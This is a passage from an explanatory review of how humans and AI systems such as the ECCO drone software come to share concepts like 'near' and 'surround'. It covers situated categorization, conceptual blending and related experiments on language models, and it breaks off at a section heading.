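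The pilot communicates with ECCO in a controlled language whose words are the names of the catalogue's entries and procedures. To find out whether a drone called ECCO1 is near its target, the pilot types ASK (NEAR ECCO1 TARGET). The controlled language avoids the ambiguities of English grammar, but the pilot has to learn it or rely on other software to translate.

### Scoring a formation

The scoring is easiest to follow with an example from Lynn and colleagues, the finger-four formation, in which four aircraft fly in positions like the fingertips of a hand. They define it by three vectors from the first aircraft:

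| From aircraft 1 to | Mean direction | Variance of direction | Mean distance | Variance of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 2 | 45° | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Aircraft 3 | 350° | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aircraft 4 | 315° | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The directions run counterclockwise from the first aircraft's nose, and the distances are in relative units. ECCO scores an observation by its joint likelihood, which combines how probable each measurement would be if the concept applied. If the distributions are independent bell curves, and the concepts being compared allow the same amount of variation, the comparison comes down to

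fit = e^(−½ × sum of squared misses)

A miss is the difference between a measurement and its mean, divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). A perfect example has a fit of 1.

The variances in the table would make the concept oddly strict about direction and lax about distance. Every variance is 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.4, whether in degrees or in units of distance. If aircraft 2 were 5 degrees out of position, the fit would fall to 0.002. If it were in the right direction but twice as far away as it should be, the fit would still be 0.78. The values are probably placeholders, since they are all the same. A working system would need realistic values, perhaps estimated from formations that pilots had labelled, because the variances determine how much each error lowers the fit.

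This simpler example uses made-up numbers and only the first two vectors, with standard deviations of 10 degrees for direction and 0.5 for distance. The rival concept is a ladder formation, in which both of the other aircraft are straight ahead.

| Measurement | Observed | Finger-four mean | Miss | Ladder mean | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of aircraft 2 | 40° | 45° | −0.5 | 0° | 4 |
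| Distance of aircraft 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Direction of aircraft 3 | 355° | 350° | 0.5 | 0° | −0.5 |
| Distance of aircraft 3 | 1.8 | 2 | −0.4 | 2 | −0.4 |

The squared misses add up to 0.82 for finger-four and 16.57 for the ladder, so the fits are about 0.66 and 0.00025. Finger-four fits around 2,600 times better, almost entirely because of the direction of aircraft 2.

A program also has to decide which aircraft fills which place in the formation. Four aircraft can fill four places in 24 ways, and a perfect formation will score badly if the program assigns the places wrongly. The concept with the highest score is only the best one in the catalogue, and it may still fit poorly. When nothing fits well, ECCO's design calls for making a new concept.

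### How a situation changes a concept

So far the definitions have stayed the same whatever the mission. To make them change with the mission, Lynn and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. In *Situated Conceptualization*, Barsalou (2015) argues that people seldom think of a bicycle in isolation. They think of it in a situation, such as riding cautiously along a busy street on the way to work, and this prepares them for what they are likely to meet and do there. Thinking of a chair on a jet brings to mind how such chairs work and what it is like to sit in one, while thinking of a chair on a ski lift brings different expectations. Barsalou concludes that no single abstraction covers all chairs. Each time people think of something, they combine features they have met often with features that matter in the present situation.

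Barsalou leaves open how memory does this. People may store each occasion separately, abstract a frame with slots for things like the setting and the objects, or overlay all the occasions in a single network. ECCO's types are most like the frame. Barsalou expects accounts that keep details of particular cases to be the most useful, because there is a lot of evidence that people use such details to categorize things. Reducing cases to a mean and a variance loses those details. If pilots had learned "near" partly from missions where it meant 0.3 miles and partly from missions where it meant 1.8, the average would describe neither kind of mission.

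The average can also be the wrong target. *Categories at the interface of cognition and action* finds that when people form a category to serve a goal, ideals are central to how they judge whether something is a good example. The best food for a diet might have almost no calories, even if dieters mostly eat foods with more. Similarly, the best distance for a camera could well be shorter than the distance at which pilots usually manage to hold a drone.

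ECCO lets concepts that are already active, including the current objective, adjust the distributions of the concepts that might apply next. Influence can also run in the other direction. Lynn and colleagues give the example of a "greeble", a made-up object, near a cup on a table. A reader who has never heard of greebles can guess that this one isn't vastly larger than the cup.

Junker and Zarrieß (2025), in *SCENEGRAM*, tested whether surroundings change what people see in a shape. They used 37 tangrams, and showed each one in a grid with three pictures of the same kind of scene, such as a kitchen or a forest. There were ten kinds of scene, plus a neutral condition with plain patches of colour. Ten people described each combination, which made 4,070 descriptions in all. These are the labels for one shape:

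| What surrounded the shape | Labels from ten people |
|---|---|
| Bathroom pictures | sink (5), bowl (2), crab (2), bathtub (1) |
| Beach pictures | crab (7), bathtub (1), bowl (1), bull (1) |
| Plain colours | crab (4), bowl (2), dog (1), seal (1), letter C (1), spaceship (1) |

Nobody called the shape a sink without the bathroom pictures. Across the collection, the labels people gave shapes shown in a scene were closer in meaning to that scene than the labels other people gave the same shapes against plain colours. The size of the effect varied widely between shapes, and "person" and "dog" were common labels nearly everywhere.

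The pictures may merely have put certain words in people's heads. Junker and Zarrieß think people really saw the shapes differently, partly because the shift was larger on measures of related meaning than on a measure that compared labels with the pictures. This isn't strong evidence, because the measures have different scales and a word that came to mind because of a picture would also be related to it in meaning. The experiment supports the claim that context influences categorization, but it doesn't test the influence of goals, since people had no task beyond describing the shape.

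Four versions of LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, also shifted their labels towards the scene, but their answers varied less than people's did. The largest version gave its most common label for an item 79 percent of the time on average, whereas the most common human label accounted for 22 to 28 percent. Some of that gap is expected, because the human labels came from ten different people and the model's labels came from sampling one model ten times, with a setting that favours likely words. A more serious problem is that a model answered "mountain" for up to 74 percent of the shapes shown with mountains, so it may have been describing the photographs rather than the shapes.

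### The test of "near"

Lynn and colleagues tried out situated categorization in a simulator. The drone had three possible objectives, each with its own sensor, and a human teammate asked whether it was near the target. Suppose that the drone is 0.7 miles from each target:

| Objective | Sensor | Distance required | Near at 0.7 miles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify target 1 | Camera | within 0.3 miles | No |
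| Locate target 2 | Camera | under 0.9 miles | Yes |
| Listen to target 3 | Radio | under 1.8 miles | Yes |

ECCO defines "near" as a function that needs two objects and a critical distance. The query supplies the objects but not the distance, so ECCO searches the active "context", a data structure that holds the facts of the mission and the words for them. The objective in that context specifies a sensor, and the sensor's entry includes the critical distance. ECCO then compares it with the drone's actual distance from the target. It answered correctly for all three targets and changed its answers when the objective changed.

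ECCO handles a new sensor somewhat better than a fixed table of distances would. Once somebody records what the sensor requires, every query about "near" can use that requirement without anyone redefining the word. Lynn and colleagues point out that the same definition could even apply to distance in an abstract mathematical space, if the context described one. But if haze halves the camera's useful range, ECCO will keep using 0.9 miles unless its context includes both the haze and a rule for how haze affects cameras.

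The test is weak evidence for the larger thesis. Experts in computer science, linguistics and human factors assessed a demonstration together with government stakeholders, and the paper reports their favourable conclusion without any scores. No pilots used the system in a study, and there was no other system to compare it with. All the queries can be answered by looking up a critical distance, which a few lines of ordinary code could do, so the test did little to evaluate the probability distributions that are central to the design.

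The evaluation also measured only one of the two partners. It showed that ECCO's answers followed the objective in its context. Lynn and colleagues say this showed common ground being established and then maintained as the objective changed, but for that the pilot would have to mean the same thing by "near" and have reason to think that the drone did too. Nobody checked either. ECCO also didn't have to notice that the mission had changed, because the new objective was already in its context. In the cockpit study with the deleted altitude limits, most of the pilots failed to notice the change in time.

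### When two descriptions fit

Partners who agree about the mission can still face a scene with two good descriptions. Lynn and colleagues call this concept degeneracy, a term they took from biology, where a system is degenerate if different components can do the same job. In their example, three drones fly in the same direction in a staggered formation, and the second could be described as "between" the other two or "beside" them.

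A made-up version with two measurements shows how such a tie arises. The bend is how far the path from drone 1 through drone 2 to drone 3 departs from a straight line. The stagger is how far, on average, the two neighbours are from being directly off drone 2's wings. Both would ideally be zero for either concept, but "between" is strict about the bend and "beside" is strict about the stagger. Let the strict standard deviation be 20 degrees and the loose one 60. If drone 1 is 45 degrees ahead of drone 2's left wing and drone 3 is 15 degrees behind its right wing, the bend is 30 degrees and the stagger is also 30. Then

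fit of "between" = e^(−½ × (1.5² + 0.5²)) ≈ 0.29

fit of "beside" = e^(−½ × (0.5² + 1.5²)) ≈ 0.29

More precise sensors wouldn't break this tie, because drone 2's position isn't in doubt. If both neighbours move to 20 degrees ahead of the wings, the bend becomes 40 degrees and the stagger 20 degrees. The fits are then about 0.13 and 0.49, so "beside" fits nearly four times better.

The mission may determine which concept is more useful, even if the drones' positions stay the same. If drone 2 is relaying a radio signal from drone 1 to drone 3, "between" is probably the more useful description. If the three are sweeping the ground in a row, "beside" probably is. The mission changes how likely each concept is before the positions are considered. If it makes "between" four times as likely as "beside", and both fit the positions equally well, "between" has a probability of 80 percent.

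### Whether to adopt the other's word

If the pilot says "beside" but ECCO scores "between" slightly higher, Lynn and colleagues suggest that the partners could follow a decision rule, such as having ECCO adopt the pilot's term. This takes little effort and is usually sensible, and people often do the same in reference games. But the pilot's idea of "beside" may still differ from ECCO's catalogue entry for it.

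Such a difference can do harm later even if it has no effect now. Suppose the pilot tells drone 2 to hold its place, which is both "between" the other drones and "beside" drone 1. If drone 3 then drops back, a drone that is keeping "between" the others has to move to stay on the line that joins them, while one that is keeping "beside" drone 1 can stay where it is.

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) offers a way to think about when to discuss a difference like this. In its main example, somebody asks an AI system for a poster that would be "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person has in mind bold shapes and little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. They agree on which poster it is, who will look at it and what the request was, but differ on which qualities make a poster appealing and how much each one matters.

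Subramonyam and colleagues say that alignment is sufficient when the remaining differences don't matter for the task. A small disagreement about a safety requirement can matter much more than a large one about background associations, which may not matter at all. As a rough rule, the machine should ask for clarification if the chance of a harmful misunderstanding, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the burden of asking. If there is a 50 percent chance that the pilot means the other concept, and the wrong manoeuvre would waste two minutes, the expected loss is one minute, which easily justifies a five-second question. If both concepts call for the same manoeuvre, the drone should use the pilot's word without asking.

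The drone also shouldn't adopt the pilot's word when the scores are far apart. If the pilot calls a group of aircraft a ladder but the drone's measurements fit finger-four 2,600 times better, one partner probably has bad data, or the two define "ladder" differently. The drone should report the conflict, because using the pilot's word would hide it.

Subramonyam and colleagues sort repairs by what they act on. A partner can add information about the situation, as in "drone 2 is relaying a signal", or prompt the other to think about it differently, as in "imagine that drone 3 drops back". A partner can also revise the concept directly, as in "by 'beside' I mean within 20 degrees of the wing". Direct repair is quick when the partners know where they differ, but often they don't. Someone who finds a poster "too childish" may not know whether the colours or the cartoons are to blame, and a correction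 may then change something that was already fine. In such cases it makes sense to look for the source of the difference first, for example by comparing two versions.

These ideas came from earlier research and more than 200 hours of discussion, and Subramonyam and colleagues have not tested them in a user study. ECCO's negotiation is also untested. We therefore don't know whether pilots would tolerate such questions, or whether a drone could detect when a difference was worth raising.

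### Would a language model do as well?

A leading language model of late 2026 would almost certainly pass the "near" test if its prompt described the mission and the sensors. It would only have to find the right range and compare two numbers. It could also read the mission briefing in ordinary English, and it might take haze into account even if no one had written a rule for it. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer ECCO to a language model.

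Models can also judge simple cases of closeness from pictures. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) studied words whose use depends on the speaker's position. It included easy control questions, such as whether an object was close to the speaker, to rule out other explanations for the models' errors. Seven models answered between 91 and 100 percent of these questions correctly.

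The results are worse when nobody has said what "close" means. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked eight small open models whether pairs of places were close together or far apart, and inferred each model's cutoff distance from its answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the cutoff for British districts was about 17 kilometres when the questions called for a yes or no, and 43 kilometres when the model had to choose among three named places. For places in the United States, it was well over 1,000 kilometres in both formats. It is reasonable for the cutoff to change with the size of the country, and people's may well do the same, but it should not change with the format of the question, which has no bearing on how far apart two places are.

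Radouane and colleagues also report that giving the models measurements, and even an explicit threshold, did not improve their answers. Models of this size are far weaker than the best ones, so the result is mainly a warning about small models, the kind most likely to fit on a drone. If it held for all language models, it would be a serious problem for the idea of putting sensor ranges in a prompt.

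Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, studied a related step, how a model turns a vague word into an amount. Tabach asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to increase the share of time a team spends on innovation. Each request used one of ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically". When the model wasn't told the current share, the ten words produced only five typical amounts. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50 percent, "moderately" to 45, and the two strongest words to 70.

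When the prompt did state the current share, that share usually affected the result more than the word did. Starting from 5 percent or less, the stronger words produced shares about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. Starting from 75 percent, all ten words produced 80 percent. Smaller steps make sense when there is less room, and in that respect the model's use of the words was situated. But a person who says "drastically" presumably wants a bigger change than one who says "slightly", and from 75 percent the model's results did not reflect that difference. Tabach did not ask people to do the same task, so it is unclear how many different amounts they would have chosen.

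The model reproduced exact numbers perfectly, which suggests that a language model could handle the conversation while a component like ECCO converts "near" into a distance. Lynn and colleagues intend something like this, since they present ECCO as a way to make systems like language models more useful to human teams.

The two parts would have to exchange more than bare numbers. According to *S-Agent 2.0* (2026), which describes a system for spatial reasoning, a model can call the right tool, get a correct measurement and still give the wrong answer. It may confuse which object the measurement starts from, or take a direction as relative to the camera when it was relative to the ground. *S-Agent 2.0* addresses this by having the tool return each number with its unit and a plain sentence naming the objects, the frame of reference and the conclusion. ECCO returns the name of a concept, which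 serves a similar purpose. A model that receives only "45 degrees" could wrongly measure the angle from north, a mistake that is less likely if it receives "echelon formation".

### What an explicit record is worth

The best argument for an explicit concept is that people can inspect it. A pilot who doubts ECCO's answer can look up which distance it used and which sensor that distance came from. If the figure is wrong, the pilot can correct it for all later queries. Engineers can also check before a flight that "near" gives the right answer for every sensor on board.

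A language model can also state its definition, for example that "near" means under 0.9 miles, but it might not act on that definition. Subramonyam and colleagues want AI systems to show users how they interpret a request, but caution against assuming that such a display faithfully reveals the model's internal state. In ECCO, the program uses the displayed number.

An explicit entry also stays the same until someone changes it. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 a description paired with a false label, such as a random string, and then asked it to label the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly returned to the ordinary word. That is a good way to treat a dictionary error but would be a bad way to treat a word that a team had agreed to use in a special sense. The evidence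 is indirect, because nobody told the model that the label was an agreement, and it had not been trained to follow instructions.

*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) describes a program that explicitly records what names refer to in a tangram game. The program keeps three lists of links between names and figures: accepted, still possible and ruled out. If "lady facing right, diamond head" fits two figures, both stay on the list of possibilities. If "pointy feet" then fits only one of them, the program accepts that one. A person can read the lists to see where a misunderstanding began.

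The program was easy to inspect but not accurate. It identified the right figure from a single description 42 percent of the time, and 29 percent after Bingham removed web images that might have revealed the answer. People manage about 77 to 80 percent, and guessing would get 8 percent. The program also never withdraws a link it has accepted, so it could not recover from an error even if a person found it in the record. ECCO would also need a way to revise its entries, because a pilot's use of a word can change during a mission.

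The main drawback of an explicit catalogue is the work of building it. Three sensors and a few formations are manageable, but a pilot's working vocabulary includes thousands of concepts, many of which depend on one another. Lynn and colleagues list scale among the challenges they have yet to meet. A language model starts with most of that vocabulary, though it applies the words unevenly. No catalogue, however large, will cover every situation, so a system like ECCO also needs a way to handle scenes that none of its entries describe.

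## How familiar concepts are combined to understand something new

People often make sense of an unfamiliar scene by combining parts of concepts they already have. Fauconnier and Turner (2003), in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, call this conceptual blending. A blend takes only some features from each concept, and the choice of features greatly affects the result. Lynn (2026), in *Conceptual blending in humans and language models*, points out that "house boat" and "boat house" join the same two words, but the first is a boat to live in and the second is a building for boats.

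### A monk who meets himself

Fauconnier and Turner describe a blend as part of a network of "mental spaces", which are small packets of ideas that people assemble as they think and talk. The simplest network has four spaces: two inputs, a generic space that holds what the inputs have in common, and a blended space that takes selected elements from each input and develops new structure.

One of their classic examples, which Turner (2020) retells in *Constructions and creativity*, is a riddle. A monk starts up a mountain path at dawn and reaches the top at sunset. He spends the night there, starts down the same path at dawn and reaches the bottom at sunset. He may walk at any pace and rest whenever he likes. Is there a spot on the path that he occupies at the same time of day on both trips?

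Many people, including trained mathematicians, don't see the answer quickly. It becomes obvious if they imagine both trips happening on one day:

| | First input: going up | Second input: coming down | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | The monk, at the bottom at dawn | The monk, at the top at dawn | Two monks, one at each end |
| Time | Dawn to sunset | Dawn to sunset | A single day |
| Place | The path | The path | A single path |
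| Date | The first day | The next day | Left out |
| What happens | He reaches the top | He reaches the bottom | The monks meet |

Fauconnier and Turner distinguish three processes that produce the new structure. Composition puts both monks on the path at dawn. Completion adds the background knowledge that two people walking the same path in opposite directions must meet. Elaboration runs the scene forward until they meet, at the spot the riddle asks about.

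People have to leave out the dates, because otherwise the two monks would never be on the path together. The meeting is emergent, since the monk meets nobody on either trip. Turner stresses that people don't solve the riddle by working out what the two trips share. The trips share only a man walking a path between dawn and sunset, which doesn't answer the question.

Conclusions people draw in a blend can also be true of the inputs. In 1853 a clipper sailed from San Francisco to Boston in 76 days and 8 hours. When a catamaran was sailing the same route in 1993, a sailing magazine reported that it was four and a half days ahead of the clipper's "ghost". The race was imaginary, but readers could learn from it how the two boats' real speeds compared.

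One can solve the monk riddle without imagining a second monk. Let *u* and *d* be the monk's distance from the bottom at a given time of day on the way up and on the way down, and let *L* be the length of the path. At dawn *u* − *d* is −*L*, and at sunset it is +*L*. The difference changes continuously, so at some moment it must be zero. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the solver pictured two monks. Turner thinks proofs of the riddle's answer also start from blends, but if so, it is hard to say what would count as solving it without blending.

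### What could count against the theory

A *Scientific American* reviewer of Turner's book *The Origin of Ideas* objects that Turner never shows how to tell when blending is not happening. The reviewer concludes that nobody could prove blending theory as a whole false, and adds that it measures nothing and makes no specific predictions.

Fauconnier and Turner offer principles for a good blend, such as preserving useful relations from the inputs and letting people reconstruct the whole network from the blend alone. But these principles apply only "other things being equal", and they often compete. The word "safe" can mean different things after the name of an animal. "Dolphin-safe" tuna comes from boats that try not to harm dolphins, while "shark-safe" swimming keeps the swimmers safe from sharks. "Dolphin-safe diving" could even mean that dolphins protect the divers. The theory can describe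 each reading after the fact, but predicting which one a listener will choose requires a good deal of information about the situation and the culture. A pilot and a drone could likewise interpret a "bird-safe" route differently, one as safe for birds and the other as safe from them.

Turner (2013) replies to such objections in *Challenges to Blending Theory*. Researchers mostly test the theory by finding a pattern in one set of examples, such as a grammatical construction, and checking whether it holds in others. People are unaware of blending, just as they are unaware of the work their brains do to see. Turner accepts that the theory is incomplete and calls it "more a framework for a research program".

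The reply answers part of the complaint. A pattern that holds in new examples is evidence for that pattern, but it supports blending as a mental process only if other accounts would have predicted something different. Turner also holds that nearly all attempts at blending fail almost at once and that few reach consciousness. If so, it is hard to count a lack of visible blending against the theory. If the theory is a framework, we should judge it by whether people can use it to build specific models that might turn out to be wrong.

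Turner seems to have moved in that direction. In 2013 he doubted that blending was algorithmic, but *Formal Conceptual Blending as a Fundamental Tool for Artificial Mathematical Intelligence* (Gómez-Ramírez and Turner, 2026) proposes using formal models of blending in mathematics and in fine-tuning language models. *Evaluating Creative Generative AI with Conceptual Blending* (Xi, Cheng and colleagues, including Turner, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems on whether they can combine distinct domains into something that neither contains alone.

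### The greeble on the table

Lynn and colleagues use a simpler example, again involving a greeble: "The greeble is on the table." "On" brings to mind one thing supporting another, and "table" brings to mind a typical size and strength. A reader can infer that a greeble is probably a physical object small enough to fit on a table and light enough for the table to hold. The reader now has a new concept with a plausible range for size and weight, but doesn't know the greeble's exact size, weight, colour or purpose.

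Whether this requires blending is debatable. A review of Fauconnier and Turner's book *The Way We Think* in *American Scientist* (2002) explains "The cat is on the mat" with two older ideas, abstraction and instantiation. People form a general notion of "on" from many cases, then recognise the cat and the mat as filling its two slots. They could understand the greeble sentence in the same way, inferring the size and weight from what usually fills the first slot.

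Fauconnier and Turner would still call it a blend, because their simplest type, the simplex network, combines a familiar frame with the particular things that fill it. So the disagreement may be mostly about the word. But using one word for both cases could mislead people who build machines, because a program could interpret the greeble correctly by filling in a frame and still be unable to come up with a second monk.

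The inference also depends on which sense of "on the table" the reader has in mind. If greebles are one of the demands in a pay negotiation, the reader can't infer anything about their weight from their being on the table.

### How ECCO would learn "surround"

Lynn and colleagues designed ECCO to use blending when a scene fits none of its concepts. In their example, several drones have taken up positions around a building. Learning a concept for this takes seven steps:

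1. ECCO already has concepts such as "between", "wall formation" and "above". A wall formation has places for several drones, and "above" relates a drone to a point of interest.
2. The agent observes the drones around the building.
3. ECCO compares the scene with its concepts, and all of them fit poorly. Some call for a different number of drones, and the others would be unlikely to produce the observed directions and distances.
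4. ECCO identifies what the scene has in common with known concepts. Like a wall formation it has several drones, and like "above" it has a point of interest.
5. ECCO builds a new type from these shared elements, with the observed directions and distances as its first estimates.
6. The agent asks the human teammate for a name.
7. The human answers "surround".

In Fauconnier and Turner's terms, "wall formation" and "above" are the inputs, but much of the new structure comes from observation. ECCO gets the kinds of parts to expect from the old concepts, and it learns their arrangement by observing the drones. This makes the task easier than the monk riddle, where the solver has to imagine an arrangement that nobody has seen.

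One example is also a thin basis for a concept. Suppose that four drones hover north, east, south and west of the building, all at the same distance. Assume that ECCO measures directions by compass and allows a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the drones all move 45 degrees around the building, each is then 4.5 standard deviations from its expected direction, so

fit = e^(−½ × 4 × 4.5²) ≈ 0.000000000000000003

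A person would say that the drones still surround the building. ECCO could avoid this error by measuring the drones' directions relative to one another, but a ring of three or ten drones would cause a new problem. People probably mean something closer to "leave no wide gap" when they say "surround", and a single set of positions doesn't contain that rule. A single observation also can't show how much variation to allow, so the standard deviation would have to come from other concepts or later examples.

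The name alone wouldn't fix this. A pilot who wants to stop a truck from leaving cares about the roads, while one who wants photographs of every wall cares about camera angles. Both might answer "surround" but disagree about whether a new arrangement counted as surrounding. None of the seven steps involves asking what the formation is for.

Lynn and colleagues built part of this. Their prototype has types and contexts, and they report that it includes an algorithm for blending known types into a new one to serve a goal. The "surround" exchange illustrates the design, but they report no trial in which ECCO learned the concept and then recognised a new case of it. The simulator mission they describe tested only "near".

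### Goals as the reason for a blend

Lynn's 2026 paper gives the goal a much larger role. Suppose someone who has never seen an Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, watches one rise straight up. It has rotors like a helicopter's, but they sit on wings like a plane's. The observer's goal is to understand how it flies, so the rotors and wings are relevant and the number of windows isn't. The observer can combine what they know about helicopters and planes to infer that it takes off vertically and flies forward fast.

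People can form different concepts of the same thing depending on their goals. Someone who needs to change a light bulb can see a chair as a stepstool, because it offers height and support. Psychologists call the actions that an object makes possible its affordances. In Lynn's account, a goal requires certain affordances, and people combine whatever features of their surroundings would provide those affordances.

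Lynn explains how this might work with predictive processing, a disputed theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when it is wrong. The goal decides how much each error counts. In a much simplified form,

total error = sum of (importance of each feature × how badly it matches)

Suppose the type of rotor and the presence of wings each have an importance of 1, windows have an importance of 0, and the error for each feature is either 0 (a perfect match) or 1 (completely wrong). "Helicopter" gets the Osprey's rotors right and its wings wrong, for a total error of 1. "Plane" does the reverse, so its total error is also 1. A blend with a helicopter's rotors and a plane's wings has a total error of 0. If the goal were to find the Osprey a parking space, its width and height would matter instead, and the observer might not need a blend.

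Lynn also wrote a toy Python program that works through the Osprey example. It represents concepts as long vectors that it can combine and compare, and it shows how goal-directed blending could work in principle. Lynn presents it as a hypothesis for building models, and it isn't evidence that brains work this way. It may be most useful as a partial answer to the critics. If the goal selects the features, changing the goal should change the blend in a particular way, and an experiment could show that it doesn't.

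### Do language models blend concepts?

In 2024 Lynn and colleagues held that language models reproduce the blends in their training text without combining any concepts. Lynn now accepts that models produce new blends, hold structured representations and may have partial models of the world. In this newer view, the main difference between people and models is where their purpose comes from. Human goals ultimately come from the body's need to maintain itself, while a language model gets "proxy-goals" from its training and its prompt.

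Lynn expects this to make models less flexible in several ways. A model that recommends standing on a chair is substituting one word for another, and the advice doesn't change how the model perceives or acts. When the requirements in a prompt conflict, a model may produce a bland compromise that satisfies none of them. It can adjust to a mistake during a conversation, but the mistake doesn't change it permanently.

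These weaknesses are plausible, but it is less clear that the source of the goals causes them. A person whose employer tells them to change a light bulb can see the chair as a stepstool as easily as someone who decided to change it themselves. Lynn could answer that the employee obeys because of their own needs. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the choice of features should depend on those needs. The ability to try a plan and remember how it went seems more important, and some AI systems can now do both. Lynn acknowledges that agents with tools and robots can acquire some of the grounding that language models lack.

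By contrast, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that language contains abstractions people have developed over many generations, so a powerful enough system that learns from it can recover many of the conceptual and causal structures behind human thought. On this view, the fact that models learned blending from text is no reason to doubt that it's real.

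Experiments from 2025 mostly favoured the sceptics. In *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied properties that emerge only when two ideas combine. A peeled apple is white, though neither "peeled" nor "apple" suggests whiteness. They tested six models, including OpenAI's o1, by giving each a noun and a property and asking for a phrase that would make the property emerge. For "apple" and "rare", a good answer is "a blue apple", since neither apples nor the colour blue is rare. The models often gave phrases in which one word already suggested the property, as "exotic" does in "an exotic apple". GPT-4o's score for emergence was about half its score when it only had to name a new property of a given phrase. The score rose by about a third when GPT-4o first gathered related ideas from a database of everyday concepts, so some of the weakness came from how it searched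 for ideas.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona, 2025) tested models on metaphors in several datasets and found that sentence length and shared words affected performance more than metaphorical content did. The paper concludes that the models' apparent understanding comes from surface features, learning from the prompt and knowledge of language. However, if metaphorical content makes little difference, the models may be missing the metaphors, or they may be handling them about as well as literal language.

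More recent models do far better than people on at least one test of blending. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) gave random pairs of things to 35 models and 75 people, and the study now covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Participants wrote an abstract description that fitted both things (the generic space), then invented something that combined them. For the economist Adam Smith and bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 described independent agents whose local signals create order without central control, then invented a "market colony" that divides its labour and evolves its own rules of exchange.

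The models found a valid shared description 43 percent of the time, while people did so 13 percent of the time. The best model on this task, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 65 percent. Finding the description was the hard part for the models, since they produced a coherent invention 97 percent of the time once they had a valid one.

The scores depend on a panel of three language models. When all three agreed, their judgment matched human judgment 75 percent of the time. Some of the panel's decisions look odd. For photosynthesis and bread, it accepted only one description from the leading models, in which an activating agent makes an inert substance "rise" into an energy-rich product, though this fits bread much better than photosynthesis.

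The human score is also strange if Turner is right that people blend constantly and without effort. He may be wrong, but it seems more likely that the test measures a different skill, because people can understand "house boat" without stating a generic space. If so, the models' lead doesn't show that they are better at the everyday blending that Lynn and colleagues care about.

Of the inventions that models made by blending, 37 percent shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair, compared with 3 percent of those made by analogy. For example, one model combined opera and documentary film into a "testimony opera" and another combined them into a "docu-opera", both with archival footage and melodies taken from recorded speech. This could mean that models draw on the same associations, as Lynn's account suggests. But the models were given identical inputs,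 so some overlap is to be expected, and we would need the same figure for people to know how much.

These results make the 2024 claim hard to maintain. Schapiro and colleagues chose the pairs at random, so probably few of the blends appeared in the models' training text. The 2026 claim is mostly untested, because in all of these experiments the prompt supplied the goal and the task ended with a written answer.

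### An experiment that could separate the two views

Lynn expects humans and machines to differ most in how they blend concepts when a blend has to change what an agent perceives and does. To test this, researchers could give an agent unfamiliar objects and a goal, such as propping open a heavy door. No text would describe the objects, so the agent would have to work out which features might help, try an object and learn from the result. The researchers would then change the goal but keep the objects, and later bring in new objects with the same useful features. People would do the same tasks for comparison.

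If Lynn is right, an agent built on a language model should do well when given a written description of every useful feature, but much worse than people when it must find the features itself. It should also repeat its mistakes in later sessions. If language teaches most of what matters, as Lupyan and colleagues believe, the agent should do nearly as well without the description and apply what it learned to the new objects. The researchers would first have to check that it could see the objects' parts, because poor vision would look much like poor blending. They would also have to decide whether to let the agent keep notes between sessions. If notes stopped it from repeating its mistakes, the lack of permanent change in the model would matter much less than Lynn suggests.

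Lynn also cites the finding by Xu and colleagues that ungrounded models miss the sensory and motor features of concepts, which suggests where a gap might appear. But this finding concerns single concepts, and a model with a poor sense of what a chair feels like could still work out that the chair would hold a person's weight.

A different experiment could test the older claim that models don't combine concepts at all. Researchers would describe an invented aircraft that mixes features of a helicopter and a plane, then weaken the model's internal representation of "helicopter" while it answers questions about the aircraft. If the model uses both concepts, its answers about hovering should get worse, while its answers about cruising should stay mostly the same. If it relies on general associations with aircraft, both kinds of answers should get worse by about the same amount.

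## How much partners must share to use each other's strengths

A machine that combined concepts exactly as its human partner did would probably be easy to work with, but it would also tend to make the same mistakes. Partners are useful to each other because they differ, but they can't coordinate unless they understand some things the same way. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) quotes a recent definition of human-AI teaming in which members have "unique and complementary capabilities" and also need shared mental models. The definition doesn't specify how much they can share before they stop being usefully different.

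### Compatible understanding

A mental model is the simplified picture of a system that someone uses to explain it and predict what it will do. In the early 1990s, psychologists proposed that teams perform better when their members' mental models are similar enough for them to anticipate one another. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of this research, each member may need a model of the task, the equipment, the other members, and how the team divides its work and communicates. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, similarity between members' models predicted how well the team performed.

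Similarity is a crude measure, though. A team whose members all held the same false belief would score perfectly. It also gives lower scores to teams of specialists, who are usually brought together because they know different things. Researchers have therefore proposed other measures, such as testing members only on their own roles, testing them on one another's roles, or checking that at least one member knows each important fact.

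Suppose a pilot and a drone's software have to answer ten questions about a mission. The pilot can answer only the five about weather and airspace rules, and the software only the five about the battery and sensors. Together they can answer all ten, even though what they know doesn't overlap. But the pilot must know to ask the software about the battery. Psychologists call this transactive memory, meaning that people use their colleagues as memory aids. The partners also need compatible expectations. If the pilot expects the drone to turn back when its battery runs low, and it does, the pilot doesn't have to know how it estimates the remaining charge.

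Most of this evidence comes from human teams. The 2022 review found no quantitative link between shared mental models and the performance of human-AI teams. One of the more encouraging studies relied on people's ratings of how well they and a virtual agent understood each other, and in another, only robots shared the models.

### The arithmetic of complementarity

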